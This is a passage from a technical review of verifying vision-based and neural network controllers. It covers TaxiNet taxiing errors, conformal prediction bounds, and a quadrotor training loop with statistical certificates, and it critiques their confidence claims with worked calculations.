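Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard, a set of rules about which values inside the network tend to accompany large errors. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images. If it rejects an image, the aircraft takes another, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. With the error rates for accepted images, the probability in the example falls to 0.4%.

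The entries in the tables are estimates, and some are based on few images. The 30.4% in the first row has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point, but the margin for the far-left band, with 398 images, is about four points. A tool called FACT carries these uncertainties through the model to calculate a confidence interval for the final probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues used it at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but it could handle only three moves within two hours.

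To get that result, they removed every answer that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet did not classify any of the 2,101 left headings as "right", but at 95% confidence the true probability of this error could be as high as 0.14%. FACT could finish only one case both with and without such answers, and the intervals in that case hardly differed.

### When errors last from one image to the next

In the three-step example, the model multiplies the probabilities as if each image were an independent draw. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. It may not hold in the X-Plane runs, because a shadow or an intersection stays in view for many images.

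Data from Watson and colleagues allow a partial test. They divided the same set of images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion matrix for each. The published excerpts include these counts for an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight:

| Light | Correct | Heading given as "left" | Other errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 964 | 44 | 48 |
| Dark | 499 | 621 | 27 |

Across both rows, TaxiNet gives the heading as "left" in 30% of the images. If the light were chosen independently for each image, the probability of three such errors in a row would be 2.8%. If the light stays the same for all three, the probability is 8.3%, so treating errors as independent understates how often they persist from one image to the next.

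Watson and colleagues calculated the worst-case failure probability over 40 steps, with the aircraft starting on the centreline and heading straight in at least 90% of cases. It was 3.0% in bright light, 55.1% in the dark, and 30.7% when they chose the light at random at each step. The accuracies they report imply that about 43% of the images are bright, so if the light instead stays the same throughout a run, the average failure probability is at most 0.43 × 3.0% + 0.57 × 55.1%, or about 33%.

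The average hardly changes, but it describes neither kind of run. An operator who saw only the 30.7% would reject the system, while one who saw both figures might consider allowing it in bright light only. Watson and colleagues still assume that errors are independent within each kind of light. To test this directly, an engineer would need consecutive images from recorded runs to compare how often one error follows another with how often errors occur overall.

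The guard also depends on the images being independent. If they are, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the aircraft takes ten images of the same shadow, the guard may reject them all, and the chance of an abort could approach 18%.

### Guarantees for a whole run

Several later studies replace assumed error rates with statistical limits on the error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes the taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues and calculates the states from which the worst errors within a limit could push the aircraft off the runway. In one test, the limit covers 99.7% of the observed errors. The study also compares steering rules that differ in how strongly they react to the aircraft's offset and heading. If a rule reacts too strongly to the offset, the aircraft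 overcorrects and leaves the runway, and if it reacts too strongly to the heading, the aircraft drifts while appearing to be aligned.

If an error limit holds for 99.7% of images, and each run uses 100 images with independent errors, all the errors stay within the limit in only 74% of runs. If errors cluster, that share could be higher or lower in particular conditions, such as early morning.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, address this by calibrating on whole runs. Dividing an allowed failure share of 5% evenly among the 100 images would require at least 1,999 calibration runs to set a limit for each image. Using only the largest error in each run requires at least 19, and the limit is valid however the errors within a run depend on each other. That limit can be very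 loose, so they calculate separate limits for different regions of states. This approach would suit TaxiNet, whose errors differ so much between left and right headings, but the study tested it on a mountain car and the lidar racing car.

Calibration runs recorded on a clear day at noon would not cover afternoon shadows. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) handles such changes by giving each error probability an interval and calculating the worst failure probability that these intervals allow. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the error probabilities there lie within the intervals. The final claim combines both results, for example a 90% chance that the system fails in at most 5% of runs in the new environment. The paper's examples are a mountain car and a vehicle that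 follows waypoints.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a taxiing network that sorts images into 15 states, so that the network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* combines an image generator with probability limits that hold whatever the shape of the distribution, and trains controllers to satisfy those limits. Its tests include a simulated landing in X-Plane.

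Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, improve the image generator. The extra numbers in the older generator have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which conditions a proof over their range covers. In the new generator, these numbers represent physical quantities such as the lighting. The new generator reproduced unseen images more accurately than older generators with up to 130 times as many weights, including on the taxiing task. The researchers tested their verification method only on emergency braking, where it reached a conclusion for over 80% of the starting states with a controller that uses colour images.

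*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes earlier work on a vision-based landing system that estimates its own uncertainty and monitors itself in flight. It also notes that studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or images from a single simulator, and rarely detail the conditions their data cover.

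## A quadrotor controller trained and checked in one loop

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet, worked out by hand why it failed, retrained it, and suggested repeating the cycle. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) automates such a cycle for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The program trains a neural network, checks it on random runs and returns the failed runs to training. When a check succeeds, the program enlarges the operating region and starts again. It outputs a controller and a region of starting states in which that controller has passed a statistical check.

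### From a certified ellipsoid to a larger region

The quadrotor's state has 12 numbers, which give its position, orientation and how fast each of these is changing. Fifty times per second, the network reads the state and sets the thrust of each rotor. The quadrotor has to fly to a given point and hover there. On the way, it must stay within fixed limits, such as 4 metres in each horizontal direction, 5 metres per second, and 1.5 radians (86 degrees) of roll or pitch. Curcio and colleagues also tested the method on a cartpole, a cart on a rail that has to keep a pole upright. The cartpole's state has four numbers.

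The set of all permitted states would be a bad operating region, because it includes hopeless starts such as a drone at the edge of the area flying outwards at full speed. The program therefore begins with a small region for which a simple controller works on paper:

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t), a(t) = F s(t), Ω = { s : sᵀPs ≤ 1 }

Here s is the state relative to the target, a is the thrust, and F is a linear controller. The first equation is a linear approximation of the drone's motion. The program chooses F and P so that sᵀPs shrinks at every step, so a drone that starts anywhere in Ω and follows this equation never leaves Ω. This guarantee holds only for the linear approximation. The region Ω is an ellipsoid. If the state were only an offset y of up to 0.5 metres and a speed v of up to 1 metre per second, Ω could be the ellipse (y/0.5)² + v² ≤ 1. This includes a drone that is 0.3 metres away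 and moving at 0.8 metres per second, but not one that is 0.5 metres away and moving at all.

From there, the loop works as follows:

1. The program draws starting states from the region, picks a few that represent the rest, and pairs each with a random sequence of disturbances. These are the training scenarios.
2. It trains the network on the scenarios with the worst combinations of low return and broken limits.
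3. When the network keeps all limits in every training scenario and has stopped improving, the program records its lowest return, β.
4. It draws fresh scenarios from the whole region and simulates them. A run counts as a counterexample if the drone breaks a limit or if the return is clearly below β.
5. If there are counterexamples, the program adds them to the training scenarios, retrains the network in smaller steps, and repeats the check with new draws.
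6. If there are none, the program lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and returns to training. If it cannot find a controller that passes on the longer axis, it restores the last one that passed and leaves this axis alone from then on.
7. It takes the axes in turn and stops when it can't lengthen any of them further.

Evaluation stages, the method from Racetrack, trained the network more from starting cells where it performed poorly, but did not require it to pass a check. In the quadrotor loop, the network goes back to training if even one run fails.

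Training uses an evolution strategy, which needs only a score for each complete run. The program adds random noise to the weights in one copy of the network and subtracts the same noise in another. Suppose two weights are 0.5 and 0.2 and the noise is 0.1 and −0.2. The copies then have weights (0.6, 0.0) and (0.4, 0.4). If the copy with the added noise scores better, the program moves the weights in the direction of the noise, and it averages these moves over many pairs. The score is the average return minus a penalty for broken limits.

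A controller that passes comes with this certificate, at a confidence of 1 − δ:

P( J < (1 − τ)β or C > 0 ) ≤ ε

J is the return of a random run, C measures how far the run breaks the limits, and τ is a small tolerance. The certificate covers both safety and a minimum level of performance, so a drone that stays safe by never flying to its target would not pass. Curcio and colleagues set ε and δ to 1%.

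### Earlier forms of the loop

*Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025) had already combined optimisation with statistical model checking. The method took a few hours on an ordinary workstation to design a control system for an industrial model with 1,276 equations. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) extended the idea to neural networks that control simulated walking robots, but kept the operating region fixed.

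Curcio, Mancini and Tronci also applied their check to 25 published controllers that others had trained by reinforcement learning. Only six passed. The other 19 may still fail in 1% of runs or fewer, because a single counterexample fails the check. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs would have an 86% chance of failing a check of 1,000 runs. The paper also describes its humanoid robot as guaranteed never to fall, whatever its initial state, but a passing controller's certificate with ε = 1% allows a fall from up to one start in 100.

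*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, from 2024, describes a similar loop that uses a proof instead of random runs. The verifier, Marabou, searches exhaustively for counterexamples, so when it finds none, no failure remains within the model. After each counterexample, the program trains the network on that point and others close to it, so that the network learns to behave well in the area around it.

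### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Curcio and colleagues compared their controllers with four networks trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of these use an additional method to improve safety. The table shows the estimated share of runs that break a limit:

| Controller | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region | Cartpole, original region | Cartpole, enlarged region |
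|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, trained with or without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 8.58% | 18.69% | 13.66% | 20.20% |
| SAC with rewards for stability | 5.26% | 14.95% | 2.57% | 7.20% |
| SAC with penalties for broken limits | 47.62% | 54.05% | 2.55% | 7.06% |
| SAC as a correction to the linear controller | 14.60% | 40.65% | 4.97% | 8.35% |

The four SAC networks finished training with similar average returns, but their failure rates on the quadrotor's original region ranged from 5% to 48%. Average return did not reflect differences in failure rate on Racetrack either.

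The zeros in the first row are partly a result of the procedure, because the program keeps training until a controller passes the check. The SAC networks never trained on their counterexamples. The new method also used far more computation. Training the quadrotor controller took 14.33 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, and 31.54 hours for the version trained with noise, while the SAC networks took about 10 hours on a single core. If the 14.33-hour run used all 1,000 cores throughout, it had about 1,400 times as much processor time as the SAC networks. The table shows that the loop can find a controller that passes, but a SAC network trained on its own counterexamples with the same computing time might pass too.

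Curcio and colleagues list this heavy computation as a limitation. They also note that the size of each enlargement is a compromise, because large steps can make the program stop expanding along an axis that still had room to grow, and small steps take longer. In the earlier study, sending the network's weights between computers was another bottleneck. Going from 128 to 1,024 cores made training only four times as fast. The quadrotor study reduces this traffic by sharing random seeds, from which each computer can reconstruct the noise.

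### What a 224-fold enlargement means

The final region is 6.14 times as large as the original one for the cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The second number sounds far more impressive, but if both are volumes, which is the quantity the method tries to maximise, the regions grew by the same proportion in each direction:

6.14^(1/4) ≈ 1.57, 224.04^(1/12) ≈ 1.57

On average, each axis of the quadrotor's region became 57% longer. The growth in volume is the product of the growth along every axis, and the quadrotor's region has 12 axes while the cartpole's has four. The growth may also be uneven. If six of the quadrotor's axes had not grown, the other six would have to be about 2.5 times as long to give the same volume. An engineer needs the length of each axis to know how far from the target the drone can start.

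The comparison also mixes two kinds of evidence, since the original region has a proof for the linear model and the enlarged one has a statistical check in a simulator. A proven region is usually smaller than the full region where a controller works, so the linear controller may also work from many starts outside the original region. The published comparison in simulation does not include the linear controller. Running the same statistical check on it would show how much of the growth comes from the neural network and how much from replacing the proof with sampling.

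High dimension also affects where the random starts fall. In an ellipsoid with n dimensions, the share of uniform draws that fall within a fraction r of the way from the centre to the surface is rⁿ:

| Part of the region | 4 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Inner half (r up to 0.5) | 6.25% | 0.02% |
| Outer tenth (r above 0.9) | 34% | 72% |

On average, only 0.11 of the quadrotor's 459 starts would fall in the inner half, so most checks would include none from there. The original region makes up 1/224, or 0.45%, of the enlarged one, so a controller could fail from every start in the original region and still meet the 1% limit on the enlarged region. For the cartpole, the same limit allows failures from at most 6% of the original region.

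Curcio and colleagues also report a clean check on the quadrotor's original region. This rules out the problem if they used the final controller, but their results do not show whether they did. For the controller trained without noise, the return floor is 448 on the original region and 460 on the enlarged region that contains it, which would be odd for a single controller. In any case, the inner part is partly tested, because a drone that starts far out and ends up hovering has to pass through it, though only along the paths this controller steers it on.

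Starts far along a single axis are also rare, even though most draws are close to the surface. A typical draw is off in all 12 directions at once, by about 27% of the length of each axis. Only about one draw in 2,900 is more than 80% of the way along a given axis, compared with one in 33 for the cartpole. Yet a drone that is hovering when it receives a new target starts with a large offset in position and almost none in speed or tilt. If the axes roughly correspond to these quantities, the check contains very few such starts. An engineer could test a separate batch of them, and 459 runs without a failure would support the same 1% limit for that kind of start. Repeating this for several kinds of start would take little computation compared with training.

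### Passing after many attempts

A check with δ = 1% gives a controller that fails slightly more than 1% of the time at most a 1% chance of passing. The loop, however, may check many controllers and keeps one that passes. Suppose that every network trained for a larger quadrotor region fails slightly too often, and that the program makes ten checks for each of the 12 axes before it gives up. If each check has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of the 120 does so is

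1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

The program would then report an enlarged region with a stated confidence of 99%. In general, the chance of a false certificate can be as high as the number of attempts times δ.

Curcio and colleagues address part of this problem by drawing a new set of samples for every check, as any retrained network requires, and by stating that the guarantee applies only to the final controller. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, from 2013, makes the same point about redrawing the samples and measures confidence over the samples from all attempts together. The quadrotor study does not describe such an overall calculation or a division of δ among the attempts. In the earlier study, the program uses the same ε and δ for every check, and the proof relies on the guarantee for one check.

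The checks may still be strict enough. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci write that a controller has to succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive runs, more than twice the 459 that a single check requires. A controller that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of passing 1,000 runs. If the quadrotor checks were as long, the 120 attempts in the example would have a combined error of about 0.5%, and the stated confidence would hold for up to 231 attempts. Publishing the number of checks and the number of runs in each would show whether the stated confidence holds.

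Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a rule that works without a limit on the number of attempts. Attempt k receives the share 6/(π²k²) of δ, the same division as for the repeated checks of the mountain car. If the check allows no failures, the number of runs at attempt k is

M(k) = ⌈ (1/ε) ln( π²k² / (6δ) ) ⌉

For ε = δ = 1%, this gives 511 runs at the first attempt, 971 at the tenth and 1,432 at the hundredth. The number grows slowly because each extra run without a failure reduces the chance of passing by luck by a constant factor.

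They also warn against always requiring zero failures. If even the best controller fails occasionally, it may hardly ever pass. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a limit of 1%, but it has only a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The quadrotor program might then stop lengthening an axis too early. Under the more general formula from Alamo and colleagues, the first attempt could allow 20 failures in 3,939 runs and still support the same claim. This controller would then pass more than half the time.

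*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (October 2026) covers repeated testing while a controller is operating. Its method starts new tests of all candidate safety margins at regular intervals, so that the controller can rely on recent data, and sets one error limit per round that covers every candidate. These limits give a bound on the probability that the system leaves its safe region within a given number of steps.

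### Flights with and without a fan

Curcio and colleagues tested three controllers in real flights: the linear one and the networks trained with and without noise. They left out the SAC networks because none had passed the check, so the flights don't show whether those would have crashed. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 metre cage while a motion-capture system measured its state. In some flights, a powerful fan disturbed the air.

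All three controllers had performed about equally well in a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, but they differed in real flights. The network trained with noise flew most smoothly and had the smallest average tracking error, with and without the fan. The other network was faster but less accurate. The linear controller was slow in still air and failed with the fan on.

On the real cartpole, the network trained with noise had the highest return in all six combinations of starting position and fan setting. With the fan on and the cart starting 0.28 metres from its target, that network settled in 1.2 seconds and the linear controller in 2.4 seconds. The network trained without noise took the full 20 seconds of the run to settle.

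The noise in training changed each sensor reading by a random amount of about 5% and each command by about 1% of its range, independently at every step. Errors like these largely cancel out, whereas a fan can push the drone in the same direction for seconds. The sensor noise is also proportional to the reading, so for speed and tilt it vanishes as the drone comes to a hover. The certificate therefore doesn't cover wind. The good flights with the fan are separate evidence, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. Even ten flights without a crash would only put an upper bound of 26% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence.

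The clearest evidence of model error comes from controllers that had passed only the first check, on the original region. On the real cartpole, the controller trained without noise failed to keep the pole upright. For the quadrotor, neither first-stage network completed the course in the manufacturer's simulator, and one crashed after aggressive manoeuvres. All of these controllers were certified to fail at most 1% of the time, but only in the simulator used in training.

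Because the final controllers did better, Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving from simulation to reality, and they propose its size as a measure of readiness. A large region probably helps, because a real drone that drifts off its planned path is more likely to remain in states the network can handle. But the final networks also had much more training than the first-stage ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train a network on the original region for as long as the final one and fly both. They would also need to check whether each flight between waypoints began inside the original region, because a first-stage controller has no certificate for starts outside it.

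### Other checks of learned drone controllers

Drone studies more often report a plain count of successes. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) tested a controller for a small Crazyflie drone from 30 random positions in three areas around the target, and the controller succeeded every time. If the positions came from one distribution, the failure probability is at most 9.5% at 95% confidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on three race tracks, both in real flight and in a simulation that uses the real drone's motion. Real laps took 16% to 23% longer than simulated ones, and lap time is the only published measure on which simulation and reality visibly differ.

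Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a statistical check during a simulated race. A drone has to overtake an opponent before a gate while avoiding the air that the opponent's rotors push down. The state has 12 numbers, six for each drone. Before the race, the program uses sampled runs to calculate a cautious region in which it trusts the learned controller. If the drone is outside this region, the program runs a local check:

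1. It finds the nearest point on the region's boundary and places a ball around it in the space of states.
2. It simulates the learned controller from 158 random starts in the ball.
3. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws 158 new starts.
4. If all runs succeed and the drone's state is inside the ball, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise, a conventional planner takes over and steers the drone back towards a trusted region.

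This loop shrinks its region until a check succeeds, so it has the same problem with repeated attempts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, but their sample of 158 runs is large enough to make the problem small. They allow a failure probability of 10% and want 99.9% confidence, which would take only 66 clean runs in a ball of fixed size. A controller that fails more than 10% of the time would pass all 158 runs with a probability of at most six in 100 million, so even over 10,000 checks the chance of wrongly passing such a controller would stay below the allowed 0.1%.

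The 10% limit is a bigger concern. It also applies to a random start in the ball, while the real drone is in one particular state. Smith and colleagues state this limitation and use the checks only to decide when to trust the network. Over 500 simulated starts, their combined system succeeded more often than the learned controller alone, the planner alone and several other methods. The system is not yet fast enough for a real race, because a decision took 126 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card and the drone needs one every 100 milliseconds.

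*ScenicProver*, from 2025, calculates lower bounds on the probability that a system meets its requirement and combines evidence about its parts. In one example, a drone must stay at least a metre from walls and the floor. The argument lists the conditions it depends on, including a crosswind of at most 5 metres per second and a satellite positioning error of at most 1.5 metres. With a similar list for the flight cage, an engineer could measure the fan's wind speed and see whether a certificate covers it.

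A proof is possible for a somewhat smaller problem. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and proves that neighbouring flight paths move closer together throughout a region. Training took 644 seconds, compared with 14 hours on up to 1,000 cores for the statistical loop. The paper calls sampling-based guarantees intractable for ten variables, which is true of methods that need samples close to every state, since a grid with ten values per variable would have ten billion points. A statistical check needs no such grid because it allows a small share of starting states to fail. The proof rules out exceptions inside its region, but some of the simulated flights left that region. The controller brought them back, though the proof did not guarantee this.
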